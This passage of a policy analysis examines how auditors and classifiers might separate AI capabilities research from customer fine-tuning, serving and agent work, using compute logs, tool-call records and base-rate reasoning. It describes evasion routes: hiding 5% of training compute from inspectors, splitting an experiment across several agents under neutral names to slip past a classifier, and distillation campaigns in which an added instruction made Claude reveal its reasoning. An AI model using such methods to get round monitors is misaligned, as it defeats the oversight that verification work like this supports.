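Communication between chips is another clue. A small product is unlikely to need a kernel that combines gradients, the adjustments computed for each weight, from thousands of chips. But some large companies train recommenders on big clusters, and a large language model may be spread over several chips even when it only answers questions. The number of chips in the benchmark may not show the intended scale, because engineers often test on a few chips first.

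The matrix sizes in the benchmark might be more informative. For the Gemini kernel, the researchers collected sizes from existing users, so the test set reflected the kernel's real workload. If all the sizes came from a pretraining run, they would be good evidence of the work's purpose at the time. They would be weaker evidence if the benchmark used long blocks of text, because processing a customer's long prompt can involve matrices much like those in training.

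The best evidence would be a list of the later jobs that loaded the kernel. If Heron 2's pretraining run loaded it and no customer-facing job did, there would be little doubt that the kernel work was capabilities research. But this evidence is available only after the work is done, and it requires a reliable record of which version of each kernel every job used. Even then, a successful kernel usually goes into a shared library, and soon the chatbot, the recommender and Heron 2 all load it. An auditor could divide the work on the kernel among these jobs according to how many GPU-hours each used, but would first have to decide which of them were capabilities research.

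## When do fine-tuning and serving look the same as research?

Frontier labs post-train their next flagship models with much the same programs that product teams use to adapt finished models. Research also uses a great deal of inference, which can resemble customer traffic. Answers that a model writes for customers can later become training data.

### Two fine-tuning projects, step by step

Suppose an insurer wants a model that answers its staff's questions about claims manuals. Its engineers rent 64 chips and download gpt-oss-120B, whose weights are public. They turn the manuals into 30,000 example questions and answers, probably with another model's help, and fine-tune the model on these for six hours. The tuned model invents policy numbers in testing, so they correct the examples and tune again. After three rounds they put the model on an internal website.

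The Heron team starts from the last checkpoint of Heron 2's pretraining run. It gathers examples of programming, mathematics, conversation and tool use, many of them written by other models. It fine-tunes for a few hours, tests the result, changes the examples and tunes again. Later it adds reinforcement learning, and the work continues for months.

The insurer might also use reinforcement learning. Some providers sell reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies tasks and a grader (a program that scores each answer) and the provider runs the training. The log would show rollouts alternating with weight updates, as it would at a frontier lab. Providers don't routinely publish how many fine-tuning jobs their customers run, or how many of those use reinforcement learning, so it is hard to estimate how many ordinary jobs like this a test would have to distinguish from research.

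| Field | Insurer | Heron 2 team | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and hours | 64 chips for 6 hours | 64 chips for 6 hours | No |
| Script | Standard fine-tuning code | The same, or an in-house version | Rarely |
| Base model | Downloaded open model | Unreleased checkpoint | Often |
| Data source | One company's manuals | Many subjects | Partly |
| Rounds | 3 | Dozens | Partly |
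| Where the result goes | Internal website | Another round of training, then release | Usually, but only later |

The base model is probably the best clue available while the job is running. Heron 2's checkpoint came from another job on the same cluster and no customer has used it, while the insurer's base model was downloaded. But researchers also test new methods on open models, which are cheap and let others compare results. Job 4418207 would look like research because it tuned the company's own flagship model, but it may only have made a chatbot friendlier.

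The data can help because a flagship model has to be good at many things. Model-written data is a weaker sign. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that data from other models is more immediately useful in post-training than in pretraining, because post-training refines how a model performs specific tasks. But the insurer also used another model to write its examples, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) points out that labs routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers.

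Fine-tuning on another model's outputs can be significant work. According to Just Security, Brookings has observed that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese labs get close to US performance with far less compute. How much it explains is disputed. Lin reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, credits the gains in its Kimi K3 model to changes in architecture and denies that they came from distillation.

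Training rounds are easy to count, but the total can be misleading. An insurer that updates its model every month will have run 24 rounds after two years, perhaps more than a lab needs for a minor release. It is more useful to know whether each round starts from the previous round's output or from the same downloaded model, but that requires a record of which weights each job loaded and saved.

### Research that runs as inference

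Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to rollouts, which are inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes how a developer could exploit this by generating rollouts on the 95% of its compute that inspectors check and hiding the other 5%. The inspectors would correctly report that the chips they checked were doing inference, even though the developer was still training a model. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues more generally that the split between training and inference compute is weak evidence about compliance with an agreement.

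Generating synthetic data, running evaluations and operating the company's own coding agents are also inference. The chips run the same forward passes as when they serve customers, but a company may schedule the work differently.

One difference is batch size, the number of requests a chip works on at once. With invented but plausible figures, a chip that handles 10 requests at a time might generate 60 tokens a second for each, or 600 in all. At 250 requests, each gets only 8 tokens a second, but the chip produces 2,000 in all. A chat user would find 8 tokens a second slow and would also wait longer for the first word. Nobody reads a rollout as the model writes it, so a researcher would normally choose the larger batch.

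The table lists expected patterns, based on how each kind of work is organized. They are not measurements, and a real cluster could differ from all of them.

| Inference | Batch size | Deadline | Daily rhythm | Customer work that looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer chat | Small | Seconds | Follows customers' waking hours | (This is customer work) |
| Rollouts | Large | Next weight update | Steady for days or weeks | Agents working through a queue of tasks |
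| Synthetic data | Very large | Hours or days | One long block | Offline batches |
| Evaluations | Medium to large | Next decision about the run | Bursts after each checkpoint | A customer's regression tests |
| Internal coding agents | Small | Seconds to minutes | Working hours, plus unattended jobs at night | Customers' coding agents |

Serving is hardest to tell from research when it runs in offline batches. A retailer that wants descriptions of two million products can submit all the requests together and wait hours for the answers, usually for a lower price. Its traffic would have the same large batches and loose deadline as synthetic data generation. The provider may also run both kinds of job at night, when chat traffic falls, which would keep the cluster's load steadier through the day.

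Agents are also making timing less useful for telling serving from research. In the newsletter article *The Compute Crunch*, Ojha observes that chatbot traffic came in bursts, while agents keep looping, retrying and calling tools. He estimates that agents use 10 to 100 times as much compute per user. That range is rough and not based on measurements, but an increase is plausible. A customer's agent that works all night would be hard to distinguish from a research rollout by timing alone.

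Internal coding agents may differ from customers' agents mainly in whose API key they use, since both can run the same model with the same tools on the same sort of program. But a key only identifies an account, and research can go through an outside account. In one example from the AI Futures Project's August proposals, an outside firm generates synthetic data or rollouts with the lab's model, then sends back the filtered or graded results. Lifland therefore wants auditors to check that externally deployed models aren't doing AI research that ends up back inside the company, and that the company isn't using a competitor's model for its own research.

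### The fields Dean and Larsen would log

Besides GPU-hours, the fields that Dean and Larsen would log depend on which of their four types a workload falls under.

| Field | R&D | External inference | Internal inference | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Owner | API key or login | API key | Owner |
| Chip type and time window | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
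| Data | Code and data sets | Tokens | Tokens | Tokens |
| Transcript | Not listed | Unless zero data retention applies | Unless zero data retention applies | Unless zero data retention applies to the input |
| Feeds into training? | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Links | Jobs and agents it started, and the agent that started it | None listed | AI R&D jobs it launched | Workloads it monitors |

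(An API key is the code that identifies a customer's software to the provider.)

Links between entries would make some of them much easier to interpret. The sample log classes a job that runs evals.py on a data set named rl-envs-v2 as R&D, although the definitions put evaluations and rollouts under internal inference. The R&D entry presumably covers the program that runs the tests, and separate entries cover the model's answers. Without links, an auditor would see an R&D job and some unexplained inference.

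The R&D column has no separate entries for the base model or for where the finished weights go, which are two of the most useful fields for fine-tuning. An auditor would have to find the base model's name in the code. The links show which job launched which, but the next job to load the weights may have a different owner and start a month later.

The table also has no obvious place for fine-tuning that a customer pays for. If the insurer hired Heron's developer to tune Heron on its manuals, the work would serve a customer but would be training, not inference. In the developer's log, the job would look like the company training its own flagship on its own chips. Two auditors would disagree about every such job if one classified by customer and the other by computation.

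The field "Feeds into training?" identifies the customer traffic that counts toward capabilities, including output that the company paraphrases before training on it. In Dean and Larsen's made-up disclosure, this traffic uses a little over a tenth of the compute that serves customers.

### The same million responses, twice

Suppose a schoolbook publisher sends Heron a million mathematics problems and asks for a worked solution to each. Each problem takes 480 tokens and each solution 720, for a total of 1.2 billion tokens. At 2,000 output tokens a second per GPU, writing the solutions takes 100 GPU-hours, so 20 GPUs finish in five hours. The publisher then prints the solutions in a workbook.

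Six weeks later, the Heron 2 team needs mathematics examples. The publisher's contract allows the company to reuse the solutions, so a researcher checks their final answers against an answer key and keeps the 750,000 solutions that match. The problems and solutions total 900 million tokens. At about 650 tokens a second per chip, training on them once takes six hours on 64 chips.

| Field | Publisher's batch | Heron 2 training run |
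|---|---|---|
| Type | External inference | R&D |
| User | Publisher's API key | A Heron 2 researcher |
| Time window | October 6, 19:00 to midnight | November 17, 09:00 to 15:00 |
| GPU-hours | 100 | 384 |
| Model | Heron | Not listed; the code loads a Heron 2 checkpoint |
| Data | 1.2 billion tokens | finetune.py, math-solutions-v1 |
| Transcript | Kept | Not listed |
| Feeds into training? | No on October 6, yes by November 17 | Not listed |

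If the researcher had requested the million solutions herself, the first entry would have been recorded as internal inference, with "yes" in the last field from the beginning, even though the chips would have done the same work and produced the same text.

The publisher's entry was correct when the company wrote it and became wrong six weeks later. Dean and Larsen imagine a public disclosure every two weeks, so the company would already have published figures that counted the batch as ordinary customer service. It would have to reclassify up to 100 GPU-hours. The delay could be much longer for consumer chats. Anthropic keeps consumers' chats for five years if they allow training on them, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026). These terms exclude business and API customers. A careful company might therefore need a third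 option for the field, such as "not yet".

It also isn't obvious how many GPU-hours to reclassify. The 250,000 rejected solutions took about 25 of the 100 GPU-hours, and no model trained on them. But if the researcher had generated the solutions herself, she would have counted the compute for the rejected ones as part of making the data. The company could also have kept only the publisher's problems and had a newer model solve them. Customer traffic would then have fed into training, but most of the compute would have gone into answers that nobody reused.

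An auditor needs lineage to connect the two entries, meaning the recorded links from a finished model back to the jobs and data that went into it. Here the links run from the publisher's batch to the filtered data set, then to the training run and Heron 2. The R&D entry lists math-solutions-v1, but the link from that data set back to its batch is missing unless somebody recorded it. Dean and Larsen's links would not necessarily supply it, because they show which process started another, not which process read another's outputs.

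Paraphrasing makes the missing link more serious, because if another model rewrites the solutions before training, a search of Heron 2's training data for the publisher's text may find nothing. The AI Futures Project suggests avoiding the problem by having companies promise not to buy AI-generated data from outside, and not to train on customer data or anything else they kept from external inference. An auditor who found math-solutions-v1 in a training run would then have found a violation, whatever the company had written in the field on October 6. The promises would not stop a company from generating data itself before a pause and saving it for later.

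### When the customer does the training

Heron's developer can check only its own logs for a training run that used the batch. If the publisher were secretly working for a rival lab, the October 6 entry would look the same, but the batch would be helping the rival build a model, and the training run would be in the rival's log.

Something similar has happened on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to improve their own models. In September it accused operators linked to Alibaba of collecting more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. The operators added an instruction to each request that made Claude reveal its reasoning, then used the results to fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar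 Claude en secreto* (2026).

Volume alone might not have exposed these accounts. The February figures work out to fewer than 700 exchanges per account. The Alibaba accounts averaged about 470 a day, which a busy software company could easily match. The prompts were more revealing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* reported that their volume, structure and focus differed from normal use in the February campaigns. In the Alibaba case, more than 3,500 accounts shared one fixed prompt, which let Anthropic attribute them to a single operation, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

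This is encouraging evidence that a provider can sometimes recognize research in customer traffic, but it comes from Anthropic's own account. The coverage doesn't include the number of campaigns Anthropic missed or honest customers it wrongly suspected. The method also relied on reading prompts and on the operators carelessly reusing one.

Even the prompts may not show who wanted the answer. Infobae reports that Moonshot secretly sent some of its customers' questions to Claude and showed them Claude's replies. A person who thought she was using Kimi may have typed an ordinary question, but Anthropic counts the rerouted traffic as part of a distillation campaign. Anthropic also says that Alibaba used Claude to develop training infrastructure and research model architectures, so work that looked like a customer's programming project in Anthropic's log was part of another company's AI research.

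### What zero data retention removes

If the publisher had a zero data retention contract, its entry would still contain the key, chip type, time window, model, token count, GPU-hours and whether the company claimed to have trained on the output. It would contain no problems or solutions, and the entry for any misuse classifier that checked the batch would contain no transcript. An auditor would know that Heron had written 720 million tokens for somebody, but not whether they were algebra or computer code.

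A provider that really deletes the solutions can't train on them in November, so "no" becomes a more believable answer to the training question. But the publisher still has its copy, and the provider has lost evidence that might have shown a rival lab was collecting training data.

Haslam (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* that zero data retention had become vital to some large users. In June 2026, Anthropic had announced that it would keep all customer data from its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, for 30 days to look for cyberattacks, but would not train on it. Customers objected, and in November Anthropic began letting businesses store the data on their own cloud services and hold the encryption keys, as Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

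Under the new system, Anthropic's software occasionally scans the stored data for signs of sophisticated attacks. If it finds any, the customer receives the details and Anthropic receives an alert without access to the data. A similar scan for signs of AI research might be possible, but it would have to work without anyone at Anthropic reading the transcript, and the customer would decide how to respond. Thirty days would also be too short for the publisher's batch, since the company used the solutions after 42 days.

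OpenAI offers zero data retention to eligible customers and is testing a system that would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its chips process them, according to Metz. If such systems spread, a provider might have little more than usage figures to give an inspector. *Compute Monitoring*, a legal article on US constitutional limits, would accept a requirement to report objective measures such as processing power or training time, but objects to laws that demand subjective assessments or invasive disclosure of customers' data. By that standard, a government could probably require Heron's developer to report the publisher's 100 GPU-hours, but would have more trouble requiring the developer to judge what the solutions were for.

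## What do an AI agent's tool calls add?

When an engineer reads a paper, changes a training script and starts some jobs, the cluster records only the jobs. If she gives the same work to an AI agent, the log can also contain the paper, the changed lines, the scores the agent compared and its account of what to do next. This gives much more evidence of why a job ran, provided the company keeps the contents of the calls as well as the token counts.

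### Two sessions, call by call

In a fictional example, a researcher on the Heron 2 team asks an agent to try a new preprint's idea of giving rare examples extra weight during training. On the same day, an engineer at a payments company asks an agent to try the idea on a model that detects stolen cards. Each session has eight tool calls.

| Call | Tool | Heron 2 session | Fraud session | Different? |
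|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read_paper | Preprint on weighting rare examples | The same preprint | No |
| 2 | edit_file | train.py, 14 lines changed | train.py, the same 14 lines changed | No |
| 3 to 6 | submit_job | Extra weight of 0, 1, 2 and 4, on 8 chips for 3 hours each | The same settings, chips and hours | No |
| 3 to 6 | submit_job (data argument) | web-text-v12 | card-payments-q3 | Yes |
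| 7 | read_metrics | Loss on unseen text, score on programming questions | Share of frauds caught when 1 in 1,000 honest payments is blocked | Yes |
| 8 | write_file | "Extra weight of 2 is best. Try it on a model four times as large." | "Extra weight of 2 is best. Try it on a week of live payments." | Yes |

Each session launches four jobs that use 96 GPU-hours in total. The scheduler's records would differ only in the owner, the project and the name of the data set.

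A reader can check that name by opening a sample of the data. Web text would show that somebody was training a language model, but possibly a small one that completes search queries for a shop. Payment data would point to a product, though a researcher might also test a new training method on fraud data, where rare examples matter a lot.

The metric in call 7 is better evidence than the job name because the agent used it to choose the winner. A false metric would spoil the experiment, which a false job name would not. For example, a team that wanted Heron 2 to write better programs couldn't pick the right weight by counting stolen cards. The reader needs to know which score the agent used to choose, since an agent may look at a dozen.

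The researcher may ignore the recommendation in the call 8 summary. To check whether she followed it, a reader would look for a later job that used the same 14 lines on a model four times as large. The agent may also be wrong about the purpose, because its only information comes from its instructions and the files it has opened.

The person's request may be the most useful line in the record, even though it isn't a tool call. "See if this helps Heron 2" would settle most of the question. But people often paste a link and type "try this", and then the reader has to rely on the data, the metric and whatever happens next.

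### How a language model sorts such logs

About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Another language model would have to do most of the reading to sort that many sessions by purpose.

The model needs a rubric, which is a set of written questions with definitions and permitted answers. For the two sessions above, it might ask:

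1. Would the result improve a general model or a model with one use?
2. Which score decided between the runs?
3. Is the method in the changed code already public?
4. Which later jobs used the result?

For each question, the classifier gives an answer or "cannot tell" and copies the line it relied on so that a person can check. The answers for the Heron 2 session would be "general", "programming questions", "yes" and "cannot tell". Only the first two would differ for the fraud session. Dean and Larsen's definition would include the Heron 2 session, while a rule about novel methods might exclude it because the method is in a preprint.

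The result also depends on how much of the log the classifier receives at once. A classifier that labels single calls has to give calls 1 and 2 the same label in both sessions, since they are identical. One that labels whole sessions can use the metric to interpret the edit. One that labels projects can connect the session to the larger run a month later, but somebody first has to work out which sessions belong together, and a team may split one experiment among several agents.

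The share of agent work labeled as research also depends on whether it is measured in sessions, tokens or GPU-hours. Suppose a company has 100 sessions in a week, 20 of them research. Each research session uses 2 million tokens and launches jobs that take 1,000 GPU-hours, while each of the other 80 uses 500,000 tokens and launches jobs that take 50 GPU-hours. Research is 20% of sessions, 50% of tokens and 83% of the GPU-hours. All three figures are correct, so a company could publish whichever it liked unless a rule specified one.

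A company also needs a rule for sessions marked "cannot tell". If it leaves them all out, its published share will look more certain than it is, because the sessions people would argue about are missing.

### Checking the labels

The usual way to check a classifier is to have people label a sample without seeing its answers, then compare the labels. Simple agreement can be misleading when research is rare. Suppose a person and a model label the same 200 sessions and each calls 20 of them research, but only 10 of those sessions are the same. They agree on 180 sessions, or 90%, even though the model missed half of the research sessions the person found.

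Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who each picked 20 sessions at random would agree about 82% of the time, since 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Here κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Two human experts would also disagree about some sessions, and if their κ were also about 0.44, the model's low score might mean that the definition was vague.

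AI companies already sort usage logs in roughly this way to study how people use their products. For a report on AI and the economy, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude a fixed set of questions about anonymized transcripts, including how complex the task was, how much freedom the user gave Claude and whether it succeeded.

Anthropic studied about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model assigned each session to one of nine kinds of work. The researchers could check some of the labels against automatic usage records, which confirmed over 90% of the sessions that the model had labeled as changing code. This is encouraging, but code changes are easy to check because the software records whether a file changed. It doesn't record whether the change was for a flagship model or a fraud detector.

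These studies don't seem to include a figure for the share of use that is machine learning work, let alone frontier research. The nearest category is coding. An earlier Anthropic report found that people used Claude heavily for coding on its website and through the API, the interface that companies build software on. About 77% of business API uses followed automation patterns, compared with about half of website uses. Both fictional sessions would probably count as automated coding, so the published categories could not distinguish them.

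Benchmarks could supply sessions with known labels, because whoever writes a task knows what kind of work it is. Three well-known benchmarks resemble research to different degrees. In METR's RE-Bench, agents work on open-ended engineering problems from AI research, such as speeding up a kernel or using small training runs to choose settings for a large one. In OpenAI's PaperBench, they reproduce published machine learning papers from scratch. OpenAI's MLE-bench uses tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests.

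An agent's log from MLE-bench would look a lot like the fraud session. PaperBench tests replication, which counts as research under some definitions but not others. RE-Bench is closest to a frontier lab's work, although nobody uses the results to train a flagship model. A classifier trained to call all three "research" would learn to recognize machine learning in general. To test for frontier research, a benchmark would need to pair nearly identical sessions that have different aims, and no public benchmark seems to do that.

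Scores on these benchmarks are also a poor guide to the amount of real research that agents do. In another benchmark, CORE-Bench, models reproduce published results using the original code. Anthropic describes it as saturated, so its scores no longer separate the best models. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) concluded in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, that existing evidence, including benchmarks, was insufficient for measuring how far companies had automated AI research.

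### Measuring who does the work

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced measures of how much of the company's AI R&D Claude does, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute. The first, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, is based on the work of Anthropic's own staff.

To list what its researchers do, Anthropic first drew about 15,000 model development tasks from July's internal work records, messages on Slack (a workplace chat service) and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude, acting as judge, assigned a level.

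The levels come from Epoch AI, a research organization, and run from AL0 to AL5. At AL0, AI plays no part. At AL3, it does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the level Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, build and test a solution, and deploy it without human help.

Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

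Claude would probably get AL4 for both fictional sessions, since a person made a short request and the agent did the rest. If the Heron 2 researcher had done everything by hand, her experiment would have been AL0 but still capabilities research. The index measures who did the work. It can't separate research from other work because Anthropic had already done that when it chose which tasks to sample, which excluded work like a payments company's fraud model.

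Anthropic's method for making the index is more useful here than the percentages. The company learned what its employees were working on from Slack and internal documents, where they explain their work to one another. An inspector with only tool calls would have weaker evidence about purpose. The rising share also matters because more research now takes place in sessions that leave a fairly complete log. In February, a log of agents' tool calls would have contained very few tasks that an agent carried from request to result.

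Claude is rating how much Claude does, so the judge might share the blind spots of the model that wrote the descriptions. Human ratings of a few hundred of the same tasks would help show how much this matters. Anthropic plans to give embedded evaluators from several outside organizations access to its data, and they would verify figures like these.

Anthropic's compute figures come closer to sorting work by purpose. In the week of July 13 to 20, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI R&D went to safety work, according to Mint, compared with about 12% for R&D that AI carried out. Both figures depend on how the company decided which jobs counted as safety work, including jobs that were also capabilities research. As IT之家 notes, Anthropic warned that safety research often needs less compute than training frontier models, so the 6% understates the effort it puts into safety.

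OpenAI also measured its researchers' work in September and relied more directly on agents' logs. For *Research acceleration* (2026), it sorted its coding agents' tokens using a different list, from Epoch AI, of the stages of frontier AI R&D. The list has six categories and more than sixty tasks, and Epoch AI calls it a first attempt, based on published literature and brainstorming. The two fictional sessions fit the categories equally well.

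| Epoch AI category | What it covers | Call in the Heron 2 session | Call in the fraud session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on and where to put resources | None | None |
| Design | Research ideas and specifications | None | None |
| Build | Code and data sets | 2 | 2 |
| Run | Training, tests, hardware and serving | 3 to 6 | 3 to 6 |
| Analyze | Experiments, models and outside work | 1 and 7 | 1 and 7 |
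| Communicate | Findings, feedback and decisions | 8 | 8 |

OpenAI found that use grew in every category between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and run monitoring grew noticeably. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what agents wrote. Anthropic similarly thinks Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals.

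People still make most of the decisions, which would best show what an experiment is for. Agents mostly build and run experiments, and those steps look alike in research and product work. As agents take over more of the planning, their logs should become better evidence of purpose, at least for readers who can see the logs' text.

OpenAI knew that the tokens came from research mainly because they came from its research organization. That label is loose, because the company calls everyone in the organization a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The figures cover most, but not all, agent use. A few people in the organization account for much of the activity, so any token total mostly describes the work of the heaviest users. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, while the one at the 90th percentile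 used more than $7,000.

OpenAI also used an agent to judge whether other agents had succeeded at their tasks. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would need and left out cases whose outcome was uncertain. Between January and July, success rates generally rose, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a person to step in at least once. These interruptions may be among the best evidence of purpose in a log, because a person who steps in usually says what she wanted, for example "ignore the fraud score, we only care about programming".

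One result in the OpenAI post shows how useful a single reliable field can be. On August 7, the company put extra security restrictions on Astra, its most capable model. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. OpenAI could see this shift because it knew which class of model each workload used. The figures don't show whether the replacement work was less useful for capabilities, and the company cites only anecdotal reports that researchers found other uses for the chips.

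### Measuring the speed of progress instead

Measuring how quickly a company's models improve is one way to study its research without sorting its logs by purpose. METR did this at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. It had access to data on training and compute, results from unreleased models, and staff who agreed to interviews (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

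METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though the true figure could be 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and found that staff used the models mainly as assistants.

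Infobae also reports METR's reservations about the calculation. The benchmarks contain tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

An estimate like this could be a useful check on a company's classification, though it can't identify individual research jobs. If a company reported a large cut in capabilities research but its models kept improving as fast as before, an auditor would have good reason to question the labels. Scher suggests a similar test for a treaty, in which outsiders evaluate models for unexplained gains. He thinks the results could only show where to investigate further, because nobody can predict very well how a given amount of research changes what a model can do.

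In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that Anthropic's newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual speedups can differ from the company's overall speedup. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Staff may find it easier to say which project a session belonged to than how much faster AI made them, but anyone using their answers as true labels for a classifier would still need to test how reliable those answers are.

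Outsiders can check very little of METR's conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check.

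The same problem would arise with tool-call logs. The lines that best distinguish the Heron 2 session from the fraud session include the score that improved and the plan to try the method on a larger model. A company would want to keep both from its competitors, so it would probably ask to have them removed before anyone published a sample.

### Adding AI research to misuse classifiers

AI companies already run classifiers to catch misuse of their models. Scher suggests using similar classifiers to detect restricted research in everything a model handles, including prompts, tool calls and outputs. He expects that adding AI R&D to the list of prohibited uses would be only slightly difficult, but that proving to outside inspectors that the monitoring covers everything would be much harder.

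A company that already has software monitoring its agents could probably add a question about AI research without much trouble. Anthropic reports that a monitor checks every action of its internal agents before it takes effect. In August the monitor examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reads the transcripts afterward and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of the most serious, according to Mint.

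Getting a reliable answer would be harder. These monitors look for dangerous actions, which are rare, whereas machine learning work is common both inside AI companies and among their customers. If a rule allowed product work and safety research but restricted capabilities research, the classifier would have to tell sessions like the Heron 2 one from sessions like the fraud one thousands of times a day. People would review only about 50 cases a week, so nearly all of the classifier's judgments would be final.

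Scher warns that people or models might disguise a workload to get it past the classifier, much as they get past misuse filters today. The Heron 2 researcher could have one agent edit the script, a second launch the jobs and a third compare the scores under neutral names. No single session would then contain the whole experiment. Judging the project as a whole would help, if the records still linked the sessions.

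A log contains only the sessions that somebody recorded, so it is hard to prove that coverage is complete. An inspector could read every line of Anthropic's or OpenAI's records without learning whether an agent was also running somewhere else. Inference needs relatively few chips, so Scher thinks this method could give high confidence only if inspectors monitored nearly all the relevant clusters and all of those clusters ran the classifier. Zero-data-retention contracts would leave further gaps even on monitored clusters, because an inspector could not repeat the check later.

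## How often would a flag be wrong?

In a cloud that serves thousands of unrelated customers, most of the jobs that a fairly good test flagged as capabilities research would probably be ordinary work. In a frontier lab, the same test's flags would usually be right, but the work it passed would include a lot of research. The difference comes from how common research is in each place.

Nobody has measured how often such a test is wrong, so the calculations below use a hypothetical test that flags 90% of research and wrongly flags 10% of ordinary work.

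### The same test in two places

Both columns also assume how much research there is. The cloud column counts jobs and the lab column counts GPU-hours.

| | General cloud | Frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 jobs | 10,000 GPU-hours |
| Research (assumed) | 50 | 6,000 |
| Research that the test flags | 45 | 5,400 |
| Ordinary work that the test flags | 995 | 400 |
| Precision | 45 of 1,040, about 4% | 5,400 of 5,800, about 93% |
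| Research that the test passes | 5 | 600 |
| Research as a share of passed work | 5 of 8,960, about 0.06% | 600 of 4,200, about 14% |

Bayes' rule gives the same precision without the counting:

precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the detection rate (the share of research that the test flags) and f is the false-positive rate. In odds form, the rule is that a flag multiplies the odds that a job is research by d/f, which is 9 for this test. In the cloud the odds start at 1 to 199, and a flag raises them to 9 to 199. In the lab they start at 3 to 2 and rise to 27 to 2. The flag is equally strong evidence in both places, but with these error rates it is more likely right than wrong only where research makes up more than 10% of jobs.

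Catching more research jobs would barely make the cloud's flags more accurate. A test that caught all 50 would still have a precision of about 5%. A test that caught 45 of them could wrongly flag only 45 of the 9,950 ordinary jobs, a rate under 0.5%, if half its flags were to be right. If nine in ten were to be right, it could wrongly flag only five, or about one in 2,000.

Assuming the test makes the same errors in both places makes it look more accurate in the lab than it would be. A lab's ordinary work includes post-training and evaluations, which look a lot like research, while much of a cloud's work is nothing like it. If the false-positive rate in the lab were 30%, precision there would drop to 82%, and 18% of the passed GPU-hours would be research. If the rate in the cloud were only 1%, about two-thirds of flags there would still be wrong.

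### Intruders and false alarms

Computer security researchers ran into this problem decades ago, when they began building software to detect intruders from logs. The classic account is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is judging a result by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. In Axelsson's medical example, a test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

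Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that produces a million log entries a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting about ten entries, so intruders caused about 20 of the million entries. Even if the software flagged all 20 and raised a false alarm on one ordinary entry in 100,000, only about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At one false alarm per 1,000 ordinary entries, about 2% would be real.

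Axelsson also worried that people would stop trusting the alarms. He knew of no experiments on security staff, so he drew on studies of people who monitor power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. An auditor in the cloud example would open about 22 ordinary jobs for every research job, and would probably start to skim long before the end of the list, which would help anyone with something to hide. Axelsson repeated old security advice that a burglar should break in during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

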